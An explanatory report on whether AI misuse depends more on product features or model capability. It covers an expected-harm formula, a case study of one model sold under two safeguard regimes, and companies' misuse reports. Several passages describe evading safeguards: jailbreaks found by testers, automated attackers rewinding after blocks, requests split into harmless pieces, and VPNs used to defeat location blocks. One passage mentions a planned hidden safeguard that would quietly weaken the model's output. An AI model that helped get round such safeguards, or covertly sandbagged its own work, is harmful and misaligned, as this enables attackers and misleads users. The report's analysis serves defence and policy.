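# Product features and model capability as drivers of AI misuse

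## How can a product change AI misuse when the model stays the same?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example to defraud people, break into computer networks or run propaganda campaigns. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on large amounts of data, and the weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. The weights largely determine the model's capability, which is what it can do when nothing blocks it and it has suitable tools.

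Customers of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally send text to the company's computers and get text back, without receiving the model's weights. They do this through a chat app, a coding assistant or an API (an interface through which a customer's own software sends requests). Each of these is a deployment surface, with its own price, limits, tools, sign-up checks and rules for how long the company keeps records. These are product features, and the company can change them without changing the weights. The abuse surface consists of the parts of all these deployment surfaces that people can use to cause harm. Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them, and whoever has the weights can ignore the developer's limits.

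Companies already sell the same model in more than one form. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Fable has additional safeguards against misuse, particularly for hacking and biology.

### From account to answer

A provider can change its identity checks without changing the model. Customers must open an account before they can use a model through an API, and the provider decides how much information to request. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Organisations also supply a registration number. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual may verify only one account or organisation,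 and people who fail verification keep the access they already had, so the check mainly restricts particular features and models rather than the whole service.

The customer then creates a key, a secret string that the program attaches to each request so that the provider can tell which account sent it. The provider again chooses what the key gives access to. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity gives vetted users abilities that it blocks for everyone else. Approval covers a specific person or service, organisation, project, model and product surface, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the model's name alone does not grant access.

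A rate limit then applies to the request, capping how much an account may send in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says these caps are meant to reduce misuse and manage capacity, and that new organisations may start below the standard limits as a precaution against fraud and abuse. The standard tiers also have a monthly spending cap, from $500 on the lowest to $200,000 on the highest. This cap can be much more restrictive than the per-minute limit. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can generate up to 400,000 output tokens (pieces of words) a minute with Claude Opus 5.5. At $20 per million output tokens, double the discounted price in Anthropic's *Batch processing*, that pace costs $8 a minute and uses up the month's $500 in about an hour.

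A classifier, a separate AI system, may then check the request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pair, in which one classifier screens what the user sends and another reads the question and answer together before the user sees anything. OpenAI may delay its response to a suspicious request while further checks run. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and a warning email, and cuts off access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each of them, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the others. The provider can change any of these thresholds or retrain the classifier without changing the main model. It can also use different safeguards in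 different products. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, for example, differ between its API and Codex, its coding agent.

The model itself runs only at this point. Its weights encode its trained tendency to refuse some requests, but much of what shapes the answer lies outside them. For example, many applications add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user never sees, to every request. *AI governance challenges part 2*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that motivated users can sometimes get around both system prompts and filters. One way is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

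The model may answer directly, or it may first call a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The tool returns a result, the model reads it and chooses the next step, and this can repeat many times. A model working this way is called an agent, and the code, tools, memory and instructions around it are its scaffolding. The provider can add or withdraw the tools it hosts, but it has less control over scaffolding that customers build themselves. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed tool call before it runs and to keep audit logs. Approving a customer for trusted access does not put these safeguards in place.

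Finally, the provider records what happened, and how much it keeps affects what it can detect later. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain the customer's requests and the model's answers. Approved customers can have that content left out under zero data retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention, because some attacks show up only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and a provider that stores nothing has to judge each one separately.

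### Five features

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which here the customer supplies. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the resulting model "more reliably produces your desired style and content". OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model.

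Agent tools let a model search the web, run code or operate other software, and use the results in its next step. A provider can offer these tools in one product and withhold them in another that uses the same model.

Batch processing lets a customer send many requests in one file and collect the answers later. At Anthropic, one file can hold 100,000 requests, each at half the usual price. Most files finish within an hour, and batched requests can also use the hosted tools.

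Free tiers let people use a model without paying, usually with fewer models to choose from and lower limits. New developer accounts at Google start on a free tier. According to Google's *Billing*, they move up by linking a billing account and later by building a payment record, with the top tier requiring $1,000 in payments and 30 days' standing.

Rate limits cap how many requests or how much text an account can send in a given time. A provider can vary them by model and by the customer's history, and can raise them on request.

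### An accounting formula

A simple product of four factors makes it easier to compare these features with each other and with a better model:

**expected harm = abusers with access × attempts each × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

The formula has precedents. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the same four factors to estimate yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. Clymer and colleagues merge the first two into a single number of attempts, *a*, and write the risk as

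R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to put in. Safeguards enter through time. If an attacker would make Q requests a day without safeguards, then r requests take r/Q days; with safeguards the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost to getting around them. To take made-up numbers, 200 requests at 10 a day need 20 days. If identity checks, classifiers and account bans cost another 40 days, the attacker gets there on day 60, and anyone who would give up after a month never gets that far. The provider has lowered the average chance of success, and the weights are unchanged.

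The table sets out which factor one would expect each change to move. These are expectations from how the features work, before any measurement.

| Change | Factor it moves first | What else it may move |
|---|---|---|
| Provider opens fine-tuning | Chance of success, if tuning weakens refusals or adds a skill | Harm per success |
| Provider adds agent tools | Chance of success, because the model can carry out steps itself | Attempts each, because each takes less human time |
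| Provider offers batch processing | Attempts each, because they cost less | Abusers, if the low price draws people in |
| Provider opens a free tier | Abusers with access | Attempts each, if one person opens many accounts |
| Provider raises a rate limit | Attempts each | Chance of reaching a goal that needs only one lucky try |
| Developer releases a more capable model | Chance of success and harm per success | Abusers and attempts, if better results draw people in |

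Fine-tuning doesn't quite fit the definition of a product feature. Offering it leaves the original model's weights unchanged, but the customer uses an altered version of the model.

Suppose 1,000 people each try to misuse a model 200 times, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500 of harm. Their 200,000 attempts produce 2,000 successes and $1 million of harm. A better model that doubles the success rate to 2% would raise the harm to $2 million. If the model stays the same but a looser usage limit triples the attempts to 600 per person, the harm would rise to $3 million.

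If both changes happen at once, harm rises sixfold, to $6 million, and it is not obvious how much of the increase to attribute to each. Murray and colleagues divide it using logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. In this invented example, the better model accounts for log 2 ÷ log 6, or about 39% of the rise, and the looser limit accounts for the other 61%. With different numbers, the better model could account for the larger share.

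Murray and colleagues made first estimates of how capability affects the four factors. They estimated how yearly losses would change if attackers had AI at the level of late 2025, and if AI could do every task in the study's two hacking benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across all nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The study does not show whether limits on volume matter, because it varied the model's ability while assuming unrestricted access to it. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, and a language model simulating experts supplied the rest. Where the two could be compared, the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower than the humans', while its probabilities were close to theirs. Volume may therefore matter more than the results suggest. Murray and colleagues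 call the figures illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Why the factors move together

The invented example changed one factor and held the other three constant, but in practice the factors affect one another. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success may attract more attackers, so a better model can raise the first factor as well as the third. More attempts can also reduce the number of abusers with access, because someone who triples their suspicious requests is more likely to cross a threshold that leads to a ban.

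A looser limit matters only to people who were hitting the old one. An abuser who makes 200 attempts because only 200 targets are worth the trouble will either stop at 200 when the limit rises to 600 or spend the extra attempts on poorer targets. The effect also depends on whether each success adds harm or the abuser needs just one, such as one wording that gets past a safeguard. If one success is enough and each attempt independently has a 1% chance, going from 200 attempts to 600 raises the chance of at least one success only from 87% to 99.8%, while going from 5 to 15 nearly triples it, from about 5% to 14%.

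Clymer and colleagues acknowledge such problems. Their model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year, and they say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose numbers that err on the side of caution. The model also assumes that attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more, which is especially problematic for the question here. That assumption may be reasonable for a novice working slowly towards one large attack, which is the case they had in mind. In a model of mass fraud, it would rule out any effect of batch processing from the start.

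How much harm a tool adds can also depend heavily on the model using it. A weak model may do little with a code-running tool that a strong model uses to finish a whole job. Companies also tighten their products as their models improve. OpenAI applies extra automated safeguards to API models that it classes as High or Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic applies its retention rule only to its most capable models. If misuse of a strong model turns out to be rare, the safeguards may be the reason, and in that case a simple comparison of misuse across models would understate the effect of capability.

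A ban stops a person from misusing one provider's product, but that person may switch to a competitor's product or an open-weight model. Overall, the ban prevents only the harm that the person could not do just as well with those alternatives.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that misuse is about the product and not the model can be read in at least three ways. Evidence for one reading can leave the others unsettled, so it makes sense to test every experiment and misuse report against each. Which of these readings are true also matters for frontier safety frameworks, the published rules AI companies follow when testing their most capable models for severe risks.

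The most modest claim is that product features affect misuse. A study could establish this by changing one feature, keeping the model's weights the same, and finding a different amount of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a similar argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, writing that safety depends largely on the context in which people deploy a model.

A stronger claim is that product features explain more of today's misuse than differences between models do. In the formula, this means that across the products and models now in use, differences in features multiply harm by more than differences in capability do. Evidence that a feature matters a lot is not enough to establish this, because both effects have to be measured and compared. The claim is also only about the present, and a large enough jump in capability could make it false.

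The strongest version of the claim is that capability hardly matters. This would be true in general only if a much better model left all four factors roughly unchanged, so a single important kind of misuse in which stronger models plainly do more damage would refute it. A narrower version might hold for abuses such as bulk spam, where an older model may already write well enough that a better one would add little.

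## What happened when one model was sold as two products?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend widely used software and infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both run on the same underlying weights. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The release was closer to an experiment on product features than most commercial launches, because neither the weights nor the price can explain a difference in what the two groups of users could get.

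The arrangement goes back to April, when Anthropic finished an earlier model of similar ability, Claude Mythos Preview. It was so good at finding software flaws and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws) that Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said then that it hoped to offer the same ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and Fable was the public version that followed.

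### Who got what

Anthropic planned a third version for life science researchers, alongside the two it launched. It would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the hacking safeguards, the reverse of what Glasswing partners received.

| Version | Who could use it | Hacking safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Off | On |
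| Planned biology programme | Selected life scientists | On | Off |

Anthropic's launch announcement calls the biology version Fable in one place and Mythos in another, so the names are best understood as labels for sets of permissions. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told reporters there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos more widely, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

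Fable's new classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The hacking safeguard works in two stages. A monitor screens all traffic by checking the numbers the model computes internally, and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Both results determine whether the conversation is blocked.

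When a request to Fable is blocked, what happens next depends on the product, even though the model's weights are the same. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In the API, the developer gets only a reason for the refusal unless they have turned on the fallback.

Anthropic at first planned to hide its safeguard against frontier AI development from users. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Fable less effective at this work, for example by altering prompts or adding small trained changes to the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. On 11 June, two days after the launch, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

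The 30-day retention rule applied to both products, so it couldn't cause any difference between them. Anthropic's consumer apps already kept records, but the rule was a change for organisations with zero data retention, including those that reach Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By default, Anthropic's staff can't see the requests and answers. A small group of approved reviewers can read them if, for instance, an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

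### What the tests measured

When Fable falls back to Opus 4.8, the drop in capability depends on the task. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model received known crashes in the Firefox browser and had to turn one into a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reproduces a known flaw from a description. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer that contains damage, so its scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed against real users.

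The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the unrestricted model, Mythos 5, attack a simulated corporate network. The model completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, and AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly secured networks that it had already entered.

The classifiers stopped Fable from using this ability in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable in a mode that blocks flagged requests, with no fallback, and the model made no progress. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. A real abuser who is blocked can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces, so these results show how the safeguards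 perform under the best conditions.

Anthropic tested evasion separately, with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a short hacking task done and could rewind or restart whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each with its own safeguards on. Anthropic had chosen tasks that older models could usually do, so the low figure for Fable 5, the most capable of the three models, reflects blocking rather than a lack of skill.

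Someone who fails with Fable can buy access to Opus 4.8, where the same automated attacker completed more than half of such tasks, so the 5% completion rate with Fable doesn't mean its safeguards prevented the other 95%. For simple hacking tasks, the safeguards mostly move the abuser to another product. They matter more for work that Opus 4.8 does badly, such as writing exploits, but the 5% is weaker evidence about that work because the tasks tested were mostly simple.

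Anthropic's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for successful attacks, tested Fable less than its headline figure of more than 1,000 hours suggests. Participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once, but most of their effort went into a public competition on Opus 4.8, which had similar but not identical safeguards. Of about 100,000 attempts in that competition, two got the model to complete a single task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition on Fable itself succeeded. Participants in both competitions had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block.

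AISI got further, with a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these interim results from a compressed period and warned against using the time spent to measure the strength of the safeguards. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier method and then got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw.

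Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreak take enough time and effort that it could be caught before anyone used it at scale. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, safeguards also work by adding time. The delay is useful only if the provider notices the attempt while it is going on. The retention rule helps with this because records are kept for 30 days, longer than an attack of several days would take.

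The safeguards also inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that this figure includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. It is also an average across all uses of Fable. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials ended in a fallback on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models work through a computer's command line. The average also doesn't show how often the safeguards stop abusers, who make up a small share of sessions and send very different requests.

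### The suspension

The US government applied export controls to both products on 12 June, three days after Fable went on sale. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic later found that several weaker models could produce the same results.

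The ban covered only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown late that Friday night. With a nationality check at sign-up, the company could have kept serving Americans.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos's return to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable would be available again worldwide from 1 July, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed its return that day. Officials thus allowed Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to return before the heavily protected Fable, presumably because they could identify Mythos's users. Sobhan (2026), in *US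 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Fable returned with a new hacking classifier that also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

The shutdown is a poor natural experiment, even though nobody outside the company could use the model for two weeks. The model had been on sale for only three days, too short a time to establish a normal level of misuse for comparison, and abusers could switch to other models in the meantime.

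### Looser rules after the return

On 7 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier that limited what Fable 5 would answer, but left the model itself unchanged. At launch, the classifiers had blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday medical ones. Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

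The August change is better evidence of a single feature's effect than the launch. Fable and Mythos differed in both their users and their safeguards, whereas in August one classifier changed while the model and its users stayed the same. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% drop in fallbacks concerns legitimate use and does not show whether misuse rose or fell.

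Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed around the start of September, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in software, a task the earlier safeguards had blocked, but it still could not write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards. The biology programme also enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. They received Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research and all its other safeguards still in place.

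Anthropic loosened the retention rule at the same time. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses had said they found it hard to use models that required Anthropic to hold their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, in which a customer can keep the records in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the change alongside the launch. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention.

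During that transition, Anthropic is less able to detect the slow, scattered attacks it cited as the reason for the rule. The risk is probably smaller than it would be with anonymous accounts, since the exception covers eligible businesses using Fable for their own internal work. The live classifiers also keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception. Still, the company gave up some monitoring to protect customers' privacy, not because the model had become less capable.

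Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, which are again the same underlying model, now priced at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and lets organisations apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive for Mythos, mainly in those fields. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for both, and the temporary exception remains open for Fable.

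### From test results to harm

Strong evidence shows that access conditions change what a person can get from the same model weights. A Glasswing partner could ask for an exploit and get a response from Mythos, while a member of the public who sent the same request in Anthropic's app would normally get one from Opus 4.8. In the four-factor formula, the classifiers lowered the chance that an attempt succeeds, and vetting reduced the number of people with access to the unrestricted version.

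The evidence that the safeguards reduced harm is weaker. The tests measured completed exercises, not victims or losses, and Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that Fable was safe to sell, ran most of them. The company says it saw substantial attempted misuse of AI models over the following months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it through stolen business accounts, but it gives no separate figures for Fable and Mythos. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because Mythos's users had passed a vetting process. Rare misuse of Mythos would show that Anthropic chose its users well, not that the missing safeguards were unnecessary.

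The record is also short. Fable 5 was on the market for three days before the suspension, and its first successor came out two months after its return. Serious abusers may need longer than that to learn a new product's weak points, and investigators may need longer still to trace an attack to the model used in it.

The case cannot settle whether product features matter more than capability, either, because the two effects are almost the same size. Without safeguards, the Firefox success rate is 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 88.4% for Mythos 5, so the newer model's extra capability adds about 80 percentage points. The safeguards on Mythos 5 replace it with Opus 4.8, so they remove about 80 points, or possibly slightly more, since Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own.

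The model's capability also came before the new classifiers, which Anthropic built because the model could do things its predecessors could not. The same access rules would have changed little for a much weaker model, because its users would have had no dangerous ability to lose. For hacking at least, this counts against the view that capability hardly matters.

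## What do companies' misuse reports show about the features abusers use?

The tests of Fable and Mythos measured what people could do with a model in an exercise. AI companies also publish reports on people they caught misusing their products against real targets. One of these reports, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), compares abusers across products. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

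### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It banned other hackers during the year, but included only cases with enough detail to identify the person's methods. It then summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques run by the nonprofit MITRE. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Most abusers wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them (67%) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network.

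Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, links to known threats |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to help with the requested harm, and a riskier interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's help |

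Claude graded the abusers' technical skill from their prompts and tool use. In the second part, the API and coding agents such as Claude Code score highest for interface because they can automate actions.

The score adds its three parts, unlike the formula for expected harm, which multiplies its factors. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a case would still stand out when one part was missing. Under multiplication, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim would score zero, and Anthropic wants to notice that person early. As a result, the score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so an account with 80 points will not necessarily do twice the damage of one with 40.

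### Similar scores in every product

About 80% of the abusers misused Claude Code. But abusers who used only the chat app, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Guru and colleagues conclude that the platform has "no bearing" on how risky an abuser's actions are.

The data aren't strong enough to conclude that people who abuse a company's coding agent are no more dangerous than those who abuse its chat app. That result would be surprising, since a chat app mostly gives advice while a coding agent can run commands. If it is right, a company that restricted its coding agent to limit misuse would inconvenience programmers to keep out people no more dangerous than the abusers in its chat app.

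The score includes points for the interface, so similar totals for coding-agent and chat users can hide a difference in the rest of the score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a coding agent earns 10 points for its interface and a chat app earns 2, and that both groups average 47 in total. The coding-agent users then got 37 points from everything else and the chat users got 45, so the chat users looked worse on intent, skill or consequences. Guru and colleagues dealt with the same problem for technical skill by removing it from the score before comparing it with the rest, but they report no such correction for the interface.

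A second problem is that every account in the study had been caught. If 1,000 would-be hackers used the chat app and another 1,000 used a coding agent, 50 of the first group and 300 of the second might, for example, do something serious enough to be banned. The two sets of banned accounts could have similar average scores because they all met the same threshold, even though the coding agent had six times as many serious cases. The study compares how risky the caught abusers were in each product, but expected harm also depends on how many there were.

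The requirement for detail could also skew the sample. A coding agent leaves a long record of commands and results, which probably makes its users' methods easier to identify than those of someone who asked a few questions in a chat. This difference may account for some of the 80%.

The comparison groups were also fairly small. If 80% of 832 accounts used Claude Code, only about 166 did not, and those were further divided by whether they used the chat app, the API or both. A test on groups this small can miss a moderate difference.

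The 80% figure also doesn't prove that Claude Code causes misuse, because the study doesn't compare the banned accounts with ordinary users. If 80% of all customers doing similar technical work use Claude Code, hackers use it at the same rate as everyone else. If only 20% do, a Claude Code user would be 16 times as likely as another customer to appear among the banned accounts. Even then, part of the gap would come from the task, because writing malware is programming and people who want to program tend to pick a programming tool.

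So the result rules out little, but it is evidence against the idea that investigators can identify the worst abusers from which product they used.

### What the product's name leaves out

Other familiar warning signs were also only weakly correlated with risk. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an abuser used had a similar correlation, 0.27. Lateral movement was the best single marker. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

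Guru and colleagues expect even that marker to fade as more abusers use AI inside the networks they attack. They put more weight on the scaffolding that lets a model carry out one stage of an attack after another, which Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls the "more durable differentiator". The main example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group behind it scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk abusers used.

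This seems to conflict with the finding about interfaces, because scaffolding is what makes a coding agent more than a chat app, but the two could both hold if "Claude Code" is too broad a label. It covers a person who asks for one script and a person who connects the agent to a set of hacking tools and leaves it running. Sorting accounts by product puts these two in the same group, so the average hides the difference between them. Providers may learn more from which functions an account has switched on and how long the agent runs without a human than from which product the account uses.

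However, there is less evidence for scaffolding than for interfaces. ATT&CK has no category for an AI that runs an attack by itself, so the team had no count of scaffolding to compare with the scores of all 832 accounts. The argument rests mostly on one extreme case, and its perfect score is partly a result of the scoring rules. Nobody can reach 100 without full marks for the second part, where chat users get fewer points for their interface.

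### A rise from 33% to 56%

The share of abusers who scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but they add that better detection may have contributed.

If Anthropic got better at noticing quiet, serious intruders in the second half of the year, the share of risky accounts would go up even if hackers behaved as before. The second part of the scoring rules also gives a higher score when the model is better able to help with the harm. Anthropic released several stronger models during the year, so the same person making the same request may have scored higher at the end of the year than at the start.

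Abusers' requests also changed, which is harder to attribute to the scoring. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6% and for developing malware and other attack tools by 12%. The typical abuser used 16 techniques in both halves. Abusers seem to have moved from preparing attacks towards carrying them out, although better detection of intruders could also explain some of this pattern.

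Guru and colleagues also write that the number of hackers using AI is growing. A rising share within a hand-picked group can't show that, because the group could become riskier on average while the total number of abusers stayed flat or fell.

The rise also cannot be divided between model capability and product features, because stronger models, wider use of coding agents and better scaffolding all arrived in the same twelve months. Any of them could have raised the scores.

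### Abusers who mix products

OpenAI has published case studies of misuse since 2024. They include no scores for individual accounts, so they are less useful for statistics, but they show more of what abusers do outside the AI product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scams and propaganda campaigns in which people used AI alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several AI models at different stages.

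A romance scam probably run from Cambodia involved both a set of ChatGPT accounts and one customer of OpenAI's API. Staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and produce daily reports on their victims, while a chatbot built on the API played a flirtatious receptionist. Victims arrived through paid social media ads, then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers pressed them for money. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

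The API let the scammers automate the first conversation, but it is unclear how much extra money this brought in. Without the API, the staff could have played the receptionist by hand with ChatGPT, though more slowly, and OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key reason people responded at all.

In a Russian-linked propaganda operation, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. The same user made them all with the same product, so neither the model nor its features can explain the difference. OpenAI attributes it mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A large share of the harm from misuse may depend on things that AI companies don't sell, such as an established audience or an advertising budget, and an explanation based only on capability and product features would leave these out.

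The February report also describes what happened after a refusal, which is rare. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model declined. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on its own computers. One provider's refusal at most delayed a group with those resources. A lone scammer with no other tools might have given up, leaving no later activity for OpenAI to find.

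OpenAI's later reports vary widely in how much harm they describe. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. Their posts got little or no response, and OpenAI gave them the lowest rating on a six-point scale for the reach of propaganda. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but the users got around location blocking, a product feature, by hiding their location with VPNs. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose American AI when Chinese models were available.

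In August, OpenAI acted against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet by banning accounts and blocking new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations limited who could sign up without changing the model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

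Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October reached much further than those in the June report. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation built around a fake research centre and an Iranian one built around invented journalists. They received ratings of 4 and 5 out of 6. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, notes that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact. AI text was only part of the effort. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian centre hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of its published material seems to have been their own research.

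The Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). Investigators also learned a good deal about the February case from the abuser's paperwork. The reports are therefore likely to be most detailed about groups that do their office work in a chat app, because a group that uses an API only to generate posts gives the company far less to read.

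### Seven kinds of harm, chosen for novelty

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has the widest scope of these reports. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

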